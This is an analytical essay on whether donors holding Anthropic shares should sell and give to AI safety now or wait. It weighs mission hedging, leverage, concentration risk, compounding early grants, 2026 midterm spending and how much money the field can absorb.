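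Selling part of the holding reduces the drag. Suppose the owner of the wild investment keeps half the money in cash that earns nothing, and restores the even split every year. The total then gains 50% or loses 30% each year. The typical result after ten years rises from $330 to about $1,280, but the average falls from $6,200 to about $2,600.

Which of these a donor should prefer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If the thousandth grant would do as much good as the first, only the average result matters, and the donor should accept the swings. If the first million dollars in a field would do far more good than the hundredth million, the rare enormous fortunes count for less and the typical result matters more.

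Borrowing to buy more shares has the opposite effect to holding cash. The forecaster who gave the 22-fold figure thinks a very aggressive investor who borrows money and chooses shares well might expect their fraction of world wealth to grow 400-fold by the time superintelligence arrives, but calls that number unstable. Commenters objected that the best investments could not absorb such large sums, and that borrowing could wipe out the investor if the future differed even slightly from what they expected. An investor who borrows as much as they own loses everything if the shares halve.

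Any reasonable forecast for Anthropic has the same gap between average and typical results. Suppose a donor sees a 20% chance of the 15-fold gain, a 40% chance of a 50% gain, and a 40% chance of a 70% fall. The average outcome is then 3.7 times today's value, but the median is only 1.5 times. Four fifths of the average comes from the 15-fold gain, so the case for holding the shares depends mostly on how likely that gain is, and on whether money could still do much good if it happened.

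## Will the shares be worth most when safety money is needed most?

A rise in lab shares helps a safety donor more if it comes in the futures where each dollar of grants does the most good. In the three invented futures used earlier, the shares rose most in the one where a later dollar did the least good, which counted heavily against waiting. Some donors expect the opposite and are holding on partly because they think fast AI progress will make their shares more valuable and safety work more urgent at the same time.

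### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most in the futures where the donor's cause most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it for foundations, and a later essay extended it to other causes, including AI risk.

The essay's main example is a foundation that fights climate change and has $1 million to invest. It can buy fossil-fuel shares or an ordinary diversified fund. Two futures are equally likely:

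| Warming | Profit from fossil-fuel shares | Profit from the ordinary fund | Healthy years of life per $1,000 granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | $10,000 | $50,000 | 10 |
| 4°C | $60,000 | $50,000 | 100 |

The fossil-fuel shares earn 30% less on average than the ordinary fund, $35,000 against $50,000. But most of their profit comes in the hotter future, where grants do ten times as much good. The foundation can therefore expect to add 3,050 healthy years of life by owning the shares, 11% more than the 2,750 it could expect from the ordinary fund.

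This works only if money is more than four times as useful in the hotter future. Even at three times, the ordinary fund would do better.

The donor's investment must also not make the problem much worse. Buying shares in a large listed company probably changes little, because someone else would buy them if the donor didn't, but a start-up may depend on a particular investor's money. According to the essay, the link between share prices and the usefulness of donations could also break down if shares kept rising after it was too late to do anything about the problem.

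Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is more needed when AI progresses faster. He also thinks Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a higher valuation. Critics replied that early money from people known for worrying about AI may have helped the company get started. Tallinn found it plausible that such money had helped with recruiting, and agreed that not knowing whether an investment does good or harm is a real problem.

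Tallinn has also conceded that the policy doesn't work well if timelines are very short, because shares in start-ups are hard to sell. Anthropic's listing has since made its shares easier to sell, but the lock-up keeps most of the existing ones off the market until 2027. A donor who expects transformative AI in 2028 would have perhaps a year to sell, choose grants and see any work done.

### The same news can shorten the time left

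*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* starts from the same link between fast progress and high returns but draws the opposite conclusion. If lab shares do extremely well, timelines are probably short, and donors will wish they had spent more earlier. If timelines are long, the shares probably won't be as good an investment.

The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. A donor with fifteen years left can justify waiting a while even without very high returns, because there is still time to use the money.

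Tallinn and his opponents disagree about what a dollar is worth in the fast future. The greater danger makes it worth more, but there is also less time to spend it, which makes it worth less. Which effect is larger depends partly on when investors notice that transformative AI is coming. Suppose it will arrive in 2031. If investors realise this in 2027 and the shares quadruple, a donor can sell and have four years to use the money, enough for a two-year research project. If the shares don't quadruple until early 2031, that project is no longer worth starting.

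A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money* thought only the late case was realistic. The commenter argued that by the time the money arrives, people will be dead or will have already lost, or safety efforts will be winning and have plenty of funding. But prices could also rise well before the outcome is settled. That seems to have happened in 2026, as Anthropic's valuation has soared and there is still safety work to fund. However, the lock-up has stopped most holders from using the gain, so the year also supports Tallinn's worry about shares that are hard to sell.

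### Rich when things go well, poor when they go badly

A question posted in June 2026, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, raised a different worry, that AI shares may collapse if AGI goes badly, which is probably also when donations are most needed. Effective altruism's donors would then have more money if AGI went well than if it went badly, which is the reverse of a mission hedge.

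The obvious reply is that when AI shares fall, the most likely reason is that AI has turned out weaker than expected. Weaker AI is less dangerous, so the donors would have less money but also less need for it. The person who posed the question anticipated this reply and rejected it, citing the technical evidence about AI without giving details.

Even if the reply is right about most crashes, following it could leave donors badly placed. Suppose that 80% of crashes happen because AI is disappointing, and a dollar then does as much good as it does today. The other 20% happen in a crisis, perhaps after an accident that leads governments to restrict the labs, and a dollar then does five times as much good. On average, a dollar in a crash does 1.8 times as much good as it does today, and more than half of that comes from the crises. Donors who planned only for the most likely kind of crash would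 miss that larger share.

Shares can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's dangers or capabilities, such as investors losing interest in technology stocks in general.

On the other hand, AI going badly might not hurt the shares until very late. A company could earn record profits from a system that later proves uncontrollable, and its shares might peak shortly before the disaster. So the shares could move either way in the futures that worry safety donors most. One early critic of mission hedging thought this was the main difficulty with the idea, because a hedge works only if the donor can tell in advance which way the asset will move when the cause needs money. The connection between lab shares and AI risk is much less certain than the one between oil shares and warming.

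A crash would be worse for grantees because so many donors would lose money at the same time. *Most donors get risk wrong* argues that a philanthropic dollar would be worth most just after AI valuations collapsed, and that only donors who had diversified would have money to give. Semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026.

The value of Anthropic's giving can change quickly. Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimate that the company's fund, its employees' pledges and the matching shares were worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. Two trading sessions later, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The estimate excludes the co-founders' pledges, whose value also depends on the share price.

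### A model of hedging AI progress

Even when mission hedging works, a donor who concentrates on AI shares gives up a better-diversified portfolio. A 2022 model is an attempt to measure whether the hedge is worth that sacrifice. In the model, a donor sells a little of what they already own (the legacy asset) and can put the proceeds into either a basket of AI-related shares (the hedge asset) or the portfolio with the best expected return for its risk.

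Three inputs mostly decide the answer.

**How the value of money changes with AI progress.** The main version of the model assumes that an extra dollar for safety does twice as much good if AI progress is twice as great. The author compared research to drawing ideas from an urn. Each draw is more likely to make the difference when AI is close, because when AI is far off, someone else would probably have drawn the crucial idea eventually.

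If AI progress were perfectly predictable, there would be nothing to hedge. The author's estimates of its yearly standard deviation ranged from about 4%, based on changes in a public forecast of when AGI would arrive, to about 20%, based on the revenues of American industries.

**How closely the shares follow progress.** Between 2008 and 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with performance on AI tests, barely above the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. A correlation of 1 would mean that share prices and test performance moved exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The author thought a carefully chosen basket of shares might do better, but that its correlation was unlikely to exceed 0.5.

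Compared with a global mix of shares and bonds, the hedge came out ahead only under these conditions:

| Yearly standard deviation of AI progress | Correlation the AI shares need |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

The hedge lost in every case to a more specialised portfolio of cheap stocks, recently rising stocks and trend-following trades. It also lost in an alternative version of the model, in which the donor's wealth grows only until AGI arrives, so fast progress leaves less time for growth. The author gave a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not shift more money into a mission hedge.

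Borrowing explains much of this result. The model assumes that AI shares return 7% a year with a volatility of 25%, and the global mix 5% with a volatility of 9%. If the donor borrows at 2% to bring both up to a volatility of 30%, the global mix returns about 12% a year and the AI shares about 8%, so holding AI shares as a hedge means giving up about four percentage points of return a year.

That gap depends on cheap loans. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* assumed a borrowing cost of 5.5%. At that rate, with the model's other figures unchanged, the global mix would return about 4% and the AI shares about 7%, reversing the gap. The true reversal would be smaller because bonds also pay more when interest rates are high, but a donor should still check loan rates before relying on the 2022 result. The author agreed that donors who cannot borrow should probably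 hedge.

The result also reverses if AI shares beat the market. Against the global mix, one extra percentage point a year was enough, even when progress was fairly steady and the correlation was only 0.2. Against the specialised portfolio, the shares needed to beat the market by 3 to 10 points. The author pointed out that buying shares because they seem underpriced is ordinary profit-seeking, which would make sense even for an investor who didn't care about AI safety. A sharp acceleration in AI progress could also favour the hedge, if it came early enough for donors to spend their gains.

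The data are old. In 2021, AI was a small part of the business of the large companies doing the best AI research, so their shares could hardly have followed AI progress closely. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so its shares may follow that progress more closely than the model allowed, though they also depend on whether Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors.

Other investors may have made the hedge more expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper largely generated by AI agents, models people who buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that would reduce their consumption. Their demand pushes up the price, so a donor who buys the same shares as a mission hedge should expect a lower return.

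### Selling Anthropic and staying invested

Someone who accepts mission hedging still has to decide which AI shares to hold. In an argument that circulated in 2026, before the listing, one author recommended that people who hold Anthropic equity for long-term causes, including AI safety, sell most of it soon. The author reasoned that other AI investments could return more, mainly through borrowing, and that philanthropists as a group already own far too much of this one company. The author's very rough guess was that Anthropic equity makes up well over half of the wealth donors intend for such causes.

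The second reason can matter even if every investment has the same expected return. Suppose these donors together hold $80 billion in Anthropic shares and $20 billion in cash, and that a dollar does half as much good when they have twice as much money. In one future, Anthropic's shares triple and its rivals' stay flat. In another, equally likely future, the reverse happens.

If Anthropic triples in value, the donors have $260 billion, and each dollar does 38% as much good as it does today. If the rivals triple instead, the donors still have $100 billion, and each dollar does as much good as it does today. A small donor who keeps $1 in Anthropic can expect to do 1.08 units of good, while one who moves it to the rivals can expect to do 1.69. This advantage shrinks as other donors make the same move.

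Donors may have another reason to own shares in Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers, as many of these donors believe, then safety grants are more urgent in a future where another company takes the lead. Anthropic's shares would probably do badly in that future, so they are a poor hedge against it. But Anthropic's success could also make money more useful, by giving philanthropists better access to its models. According to the argument for selling, such effects roughly cancel out.

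The author considered higher returns about five times as important as overexposure, though some collaborators disagreed. The argument from higher returns is also harder to check. When a commenter asked which investments would do better, the author named some AI-focused funds, options on semiconductor shares, and AI stocks bought with borrowed money, but said they could not make a persuasive case for these.

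The stock's risk gives the claim some support. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic's stock was two to three times as risky as a fund of AI and semiconductor companies. Suppose such a fund returns 15% a year at half of Anthropic's risk. An investor who borrows at 5.5% to double the money they put in the fund can expect 24.5% a year on their own money, for about the same risk as holding Anthropic. Anthropic's stock would need a higher expected return than that to be worth keeping.

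Past returns look even better, but mostly in hindsight. The commenter who used the 5.5% rate calculated that Nvidia shares bought with that much borrowing had grown about fortyfold since January 2021, or 120% a year. A mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC had returned 64% a year, though the commenter admitted to some cherry-picking. An investor who took out the same loan just before Nvidia's fall in 2022 would have lost everything.

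Replacing Anthropic shares with other AI shares also doesn't protect a donor against a crash in the whole industry, and borrowing to invest increases the losses in such a crash. A donor whose main fear is that every safety funder will run out of money at once should want some assets whose value depends little on AI. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* acknowledges a strong case for concentrating investments in AI but suggests that the safety community has overdone it.

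The argument for selling came with doubts about the effects of large sales. Its author's quick estimate, described as unstable, was that selling 10% of the company (about 1.8 billion shares) evenly over the six months after the listing would lower the share price by 8%. That is far more shares than investors bought in the listing itself. A lower price would hurt other shareholders and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. But large sales would have some of this effect whenever they happened, so waiting would not avoid it.

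Investors might also lose confidence if they saw the co-founders selling most of their shares. The founders' pledges to give away 80% offer a reason for selling other than pessimism, but the timing could still alarm investors. The author's remaining worry is that the founders would lose voting control, but their special share now makes this look like a much smaller concern.

Some commenters objected on ethical grounds. One thought a fund that backs new chip technology could speed up AI much more than holding Anthropic shares would. Another expected buying large public stocks to have only a slight effect, but worried about the investor's judgement, since people who profit from an AI boom have a reason to hope for one and to play down its risks. The concern about judgement applies at least as much to keeping the Anthropic shares.

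These arguments are all about what to own, and a donor who accepts them could sell and still wait years to make a grant. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* also urges shareholders to donate most of the money straight away. Its case depends mainly on how much more an early grant can achieve than a later one.

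## Why might a grant made now do more good?

Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez published *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* in September 2025, fourteen months before Anthropic's listing. They want shareholders to donate early partly because they expect a lot of other money to reach the field within a year or two, which would make each later dollar matter less. They also think good projects lack money today, and that early grants build the organisations that later donors will need. They admit the piece is one-sided and are only "somewhat confident" in its main conclusions.

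The expectation that other donors will bring more money has held up well so far. One commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gave Anthropic a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so.

An essay written a few months before the 2026 midterm elections urges small donors to front-load, which means giving more in the early years than they would on an even schedule. Its author, who works on AI safety communications and policy, wants more "unhobbled" donors, who give quickly, back risky new projects and forgo the tax deduction so that their money can pay for lobbying. The author is confident that donors should front-load but much less sure how large the advantage is, and its size matters a great deal to a donor whose shares may triple.

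Jeff Kaufman gave two reasons for front-loading donations in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, a LessWrong post from May 2026. Early money can help set up organisations that will spend later money well, and, more importantly to him, he thinks transformative AI is coming very quickly. Only the first reason could still hold if transformative AI were fifteen years away.

### How an early grant can compound

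An organisation's growth can compound, as an investment's does, because staff train newer staff and good results attract other funders. Eth and Perez argue that successful organisations often grow exponentially, so a grant that removes an obstacle to growth today leaves the organisation larger in every later year.

Suppose a research group has five researchers, who each cost $200,000 a year, and the group doubles in size every year. A donor with $1 million of lab shares can pay for five more researchers now, or hold the shares, which also double in value every year, and give everything away in the fourth year.

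| Year | Researchers without the early grant | Researchers with it | Extra researchers | Researchers the shares could pay for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

In the fourth year, the two choices produce the same amount of research. But by then the early grant has already produced 35 extra researcher-years, so its total is 75, compared with 40 for waiting.

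The table doesn't show who pays for the extra researchers in years two to four. They cost $14 million, and the donor paid only for the first five researchers. If other funders would have spent that $14 million on equally good work, the early grant added only five researcher-years, and waiting would have done eight times as much good. The early grant does much more good than waiting only if money is scarce now and good organisations are scarce later, which is roughly what Eth and Perez predict.

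A lack of money also has to be what limits the group's growth. If another funder would have given the same $1 million six months later, the donor's grant only gets the money to the group six months sooner. A commenter on the post thought that Open Philanthropy could already have been spending ten times as much, and blamed the shortfall on excessive caution and difficulty in expanding its grantmaking. More money for that funder wouldn't help, but a donor can get around the problem by finding and funding a good group directly. Another commenter had given someone £10,000 for six months of study, and the recipient went on to write what was then the third most upvoted piece of research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. This is a hand-picked success, but it shows that the lack of a small sum can sometimes be the obstacle.

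The case for giving early also depends on the group's output growing in proportion to its staff. If each doubling of the staff raises output by only half, the early grant adds the equivalent of about 20 researcher-years. A donor who waited could spend $8 million on eight new groups of five people and get 40 researcher-years, if eight good new groups existed.

Few organisations double every year for long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how to prepare for advanced AI, puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. If the group grew by 25% a year and other funders kept paying the salaries, the early grant would produce about 29 researcher-years over the four years. Shares that doubled every year would pay for 40, while shares that grew by 30% a year would pay for 11.

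A model in Cotton-Barratt (2015), *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, leads to a simpler rule, in which a donor can just compare the growth of the shares with the growth of the field. The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that each doubling of the total work on a problem raises the chance of solving it by about the same amount, which might be true when nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The second is that the field grows exponentially from its own past work, so a grant that adds 1% to that work today leaves the total 1% higher at every later date.

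For example, $10 million adds 1% to a field's $1 billion of past work. If the shares triple while the field doubles, the later gift adds 1.5%, so waiting is better. If the field quadruples instead, the later gift adds only 0.75%. Cotton-Barratt thought the growth assumptions were probably unrealistic, since fields don't grow exponentially forever and some of their growth comes from outside events.

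### Work that takes years to mature

A larger grant can't give someone five years of experience in one year. Suppose a fellowship recruits a graduate in 2027 who needs three years of training and supervised research before leading a project. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, that graduate will have had two years to lead projects. A similar graduate recruited in 2029 would have had none, even if the donor had become ten times richer by then.

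Reputation also takes time to build. Officials and journalists are more likely to trust a research organisation that has given them accurate advice for several years, and a large grant can't quickly create that record.

This argument weakens if timelines are very short, because even a grant made today may not have time to produce results. Eth and Perez point to the Civil Rights Act of 1957, a limited law that set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965, but that sequence took eight years. Forethought thinks that outreach to students is worth much less if AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do by 2035. So a donor who expects transformative AI in two years has a reason to grant quickly, but should probably give to experienced people who can use the money at once.

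The essay on unhobbled donors argues that small donors should start new organisations rather than enlarge established ones. New foundations with billions to give will at first lack the staff to create projects, so they will choose among existing organisations. Someone who spends $300,000 starting a group in 2026 may therefore determine where a foundation can put $10 million in 2028. The essay adds that existing large funders often take three to six months to decide on a good project.

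Starting organisations early can also make mistakes more harmful, because an early grant can help a misguided project gain staff, a reputation and a better chance of later funding. Informed people disagree about which projects are misguided. Eth and Perez recommended METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and Horizon, which places people in government. One commenter, a former Horizon donor, doubted that its placements had time to work on AI safety, and worried that AI companies could use METR's tests to improve their models.

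If one early grant in five does as much harm as each of the others does good, early giving does 60% as much good as it would if every grant succeeded. If waiting a year cut the failures to one in ten, that figure would rise to 80%, a gain of a third. But waiting would lose more than that if the good projects would have doubled in the meantime.

### Being ready for a political opening

Eth and Perez think money for influencing AI policy is especially scarce. In 2025 they estimated that AI safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, up from almost nothing a couple of years earlier, and they thought this could grow tenfold or more.

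One argument for early policy grants is that nobody knows when a chance to pass a law will come. Suppose an AI accident in March leads a Senate committee to draft a bill by June. The committee's staff will call people whose advice they already trust. A policy group that a donor funded the year before can send them draft text that week, while one that receives its first grant in April will still be hiring.

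But the next opening might come in 2027 or 2030, so this is a reason to fund policy work every year. As Eth and Perez say, it supports raising spending from a very low level, but not giving everything away at once.

Some opportunities for political giving expire. US law limits a donor to $7,000 for each candidate's campaign in an election cycle, and a donor who gives nothing in one cycle can't give $14,000 in the next. The limit also doesn't rise when the donor's shares grow, so there is almost no financial reason to delay this kind of giving.

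The essay on unhobbled donors adds that the first people to define an issue can influence everyone who takes it up later. It credits Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, with spreading the idea that AI development is a race. A rival idea now has to compete with one that many officials already know.

### The rising price of influence

Political influence may also become more expensive. Many opponents of AI regulation own AI shares, so a boom that enriches safety donors enriches these opponents too. Waiting increases a donor's percentage of the combined budget only if the donor's wealth grows faster than the opponents' budget. Suppose a donor has $10 million and the opponents have $100 million, so the donor has 9% of the total. If the donor's shares triple in value while the opponents' budget quadruples, the donor will have $30 million but only 7%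 of the total.

Eth and Perez also expected politicians to pay less attention to donors once many voters cared about AI. In 2025 hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI policy. After an accident or mass unemployment, many people might, and politicians who feared losing their votes would have less reason to listen to lobbyists. Groups with established relationships could still help decide the details of a popular law.

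The 2026 midterms were an early test of these predictions. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. (Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few of the industry's leading figures gave more than $180 million to affiliated political groups before the elections. That total includes money on both sides of the regulation debate.

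The side that favours stronger safeguards also became richer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First super PAC network, and barred it from using the money on elections. In 2025, $1 million was a tenth of what safety advocates spent on US policy in a year, but by late 2026 it was a fortieth of Anthropic's gifts to this one group. The warning about price was therefore right for donors who wanted to provide a large share of the funding.

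The congressional primary in New York's 12th District shows how quickly costs rose. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First spent more on this one race than the whole safety side had spent on US policy in a year, and the seat might have gone to someone with similar views anyway.

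AI super PACs spent $79 million over the whole election cycle, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The cryptocurrency industry spent $170 million of the two industries' $250 million total (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*).

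Voters did come to care more about AI. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. But these results are weak evidence that campaign spending had stopped influencing elections. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, but Republicans did badly in general that night. Public First spent about $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting another Republican, who won it but then lost to the Democrat.

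The results weaken one argument for spending faster. Manifund had pointed to the 2026 elections, which it expected to cost $20 billion, as an obvious place for large donors to put more money. The AI groups' $79 million was only 0.4% of that, so elections could certainly take more, but it is much less clear whether more money would have changed who won.

The warning that opportunities will disappear looks weaker than the warning about price. Donors can no longer fund a 2026 campaign, but by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and one is only a discussion draft, so a grant in 2027 could still help shape them.

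That grant would do the most good if it went to a group that already knew the people writing the bills. A donor who helped a group build those relationships in 2025 has therefore done better than one who saved the money for the elections. A donor who waited can still fund the same group, but will probably be one of many donors.

### Which timelines should early money aim at?

Forethought disputes the idea that donors should give as if transformative AI were two years away, even though delay does the most harm in those futures. Its note compares how much good the same person or donor could do, which it calls leverage, in futures where AI systems carry out all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves aside how likely each future is.

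Scenarios in which transformative AI comes soon are more neglected, and they probably carry a higher risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that follows is likely to go well. Two Forethought researchers each estimated the chance of that by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids rule by a tiny group, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have power, and that those people don't go badly wrong as they reflect and bargain with others.

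| AI does all AI research by the end of | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these estimates, preventing a takeover does 29% or 54% more good in the 2035 future than in the 2027 one. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 future would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future.

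Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well be able to do useful work even if transformative AI comes soon, and should focus on short timelines. It is less convinced that funders can, because the field would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. It therefore suggests that funders focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives closer to 2035. An engineer with $100,000 to give doesn't have the problem of spending billions quickly, so the advice fits large donors better than small ones.

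The estimates are also fragile. The authors say that making them on a different day could have put 2027 first.

Cotton-Barratt's older models suggest a similar split between kinds of work. He compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with work for AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He used median guesses by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought that the earlier arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct research on the nearer problem was worth about three times as much as research on the later one. In the model where work attracts more work, the result was 0.66, so work on the later problem was worth about 1.5 times as much.

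Donors aiming at 2035 may need to give well before then, because a training programme or a new institute may take most of the intervening years to mature. Forethought itself notes that people sometimes lose something by putting off work meant for long timelines. Its argument weakens the case for rushing money into projects that produce results by 2028, but it fits well with early grants for recruitment and new organisations.

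Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to be most valuable if transformative AI comes soon, because a longer wait leaves more time for a slump or for competitors to overtake those companies. A donor who keeps everything in Anthropic shares to fund grants in the mid-2030s is therefore relying on an investment that would probably do best if transformative AI came sooner.

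## How much money can the field use, and what happens when other donors' money arrives?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use in a year before further grants do much less good. A donor deciding when to give needs to know how close AI safety is to that limit today, and how close it will be once other people with lab shares start giving.

The forecaster who expected Anthropic's shares to grow 22-fold also estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. About $1.2 billion of that would come from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. The total had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

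Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) works funder by funder, from public statements and some guesswork. Its figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $200 million | 18 |
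| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for by Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons, a grant platform announced in July 2026 | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | $53 million | 8 |

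Without the OpenAI Foundation the total is $1.6 billion, the same as the forecaster's. The match is partly luck, because some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of them.

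The growth rate is harder to estimate than the total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its annual commitments doubled in 2025 and were expected to nearly triple in 2026, much faster than growth of 1.6 times.

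But a commitment counts in the year the funder makes it, and grantees often spend the money over several years. For example, a $68 million grant recommended in 2026 for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will cover three years at less than $23 million a year. The field's actual spending has probably grown more slowly than these commitments. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. To reach $1.6 billion nine years later, the total multiplied by about 1.8 a year on average, although the two estimates don't count exactly the same things.

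Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in giving for 2025, but that total covers everything it funds, including global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI.

### The $7 billion estimate

The same forecaster estimated that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in present value, which is the amount a donor would have to set aside and invest today to cover that future spending.

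Suppose the field costs $1.5 billion this year, its costs grow 1.6 times a year, and investments double every year. Next year the field will cost $2.4 billion, which $1.2 billion invested today would cover. The year after that, it will cost $3.84 billion, which would take $960 million today. Each further year takes 20% less money today than the one before, so the total needed today is finite even if spending keeps growing at this rate forever.

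Nonprofits spend money throughout the year, so the exact sum is an integral. It comes to $1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6), or $6.7 billion, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The forecaster guessed that more than $100 billion in present value would eventually be available for AI safety. If so, philanthropists could fund the whole nonprofit field with less than a tenth of that, and would have no reason to ration money now. The forecaster thought philanthropists were underspending, and guessed that another $1 billion for nonprofits would do as much good as cutting the risk of AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points.

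The $6.7 billion figure is unstable, as its author acknowledged, because 1.6 is close to 2. The table shows what happens with other inputs, and with a date by which the spending ends:

| Growth in the field's costs | Investment growth | Cost over 5 years | Cost over 10 years | Cost with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times a year | 2 times a year | $4.5 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
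| 1.9 times a year | 2 times a year | $6.6 billion | $11.7 billion | $29 billion |
| 2 times a year | 2 times a year | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | No limit |
| 1.6 times a year | 1.3 times a year | $13 billion | $50 billion | No limit |

The figures in the last column vary widely, mostly because of spending in the distant future. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years needs between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion under the first three sets of inputs, which isn't a wide range. The return on investments matters more. A return of 30% a year for ten years, which would be very high by ordinary standards, raises the ten-year cost from $6 billion to $50 billion.

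A more basic limitation is that the calculation estimates what the field would cost if it kept growing at its recent pace, not how much it could usefully spend. If donors could triple the field's useful output next year by tripling its budget, $7 billion would be far too little. But very fast growth can't last. If spending grew for five years at the 2026 growth rate of Coefficient Giving's commitments, the field would be spending about $280 billion a year by the end, close to half of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

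### What slows the money down

Very few people decide which AI safety projects deserve a grant. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million that year. A colleague guessed that between 30 and 60 people worldwide were seriously assessing AI safety grants. Manifund's staff numbers for 2026 are higher, at about 140, but they include people in operations and communications. Even with 140 people, each would have to give out about $13 million this year.

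More assessors seem to lead to more grants. The technical safety team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same, which suggests that good projects were not running out. But the team was judging its own work, and many of those grants were too recent to have produced much.

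A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, predicted that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When the organisation hires one person fewer than planned, it usually grants that money a year later.

Applicants also wait. Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed on 22 April and the results came out on 30 September, which fits the three to six months reported for large funders. Manifund reports that the round led to $63 million in recommended grants, against an initial estimate of $14–28 million, and that the head of the organisation running it admitted the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty". Some projects that the round's assessors had wanted to fund didn't receive funding.

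Other funders have become much faster. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and most of its grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Funders can therefore speed up decisions without waiting years for a new generation of experts.

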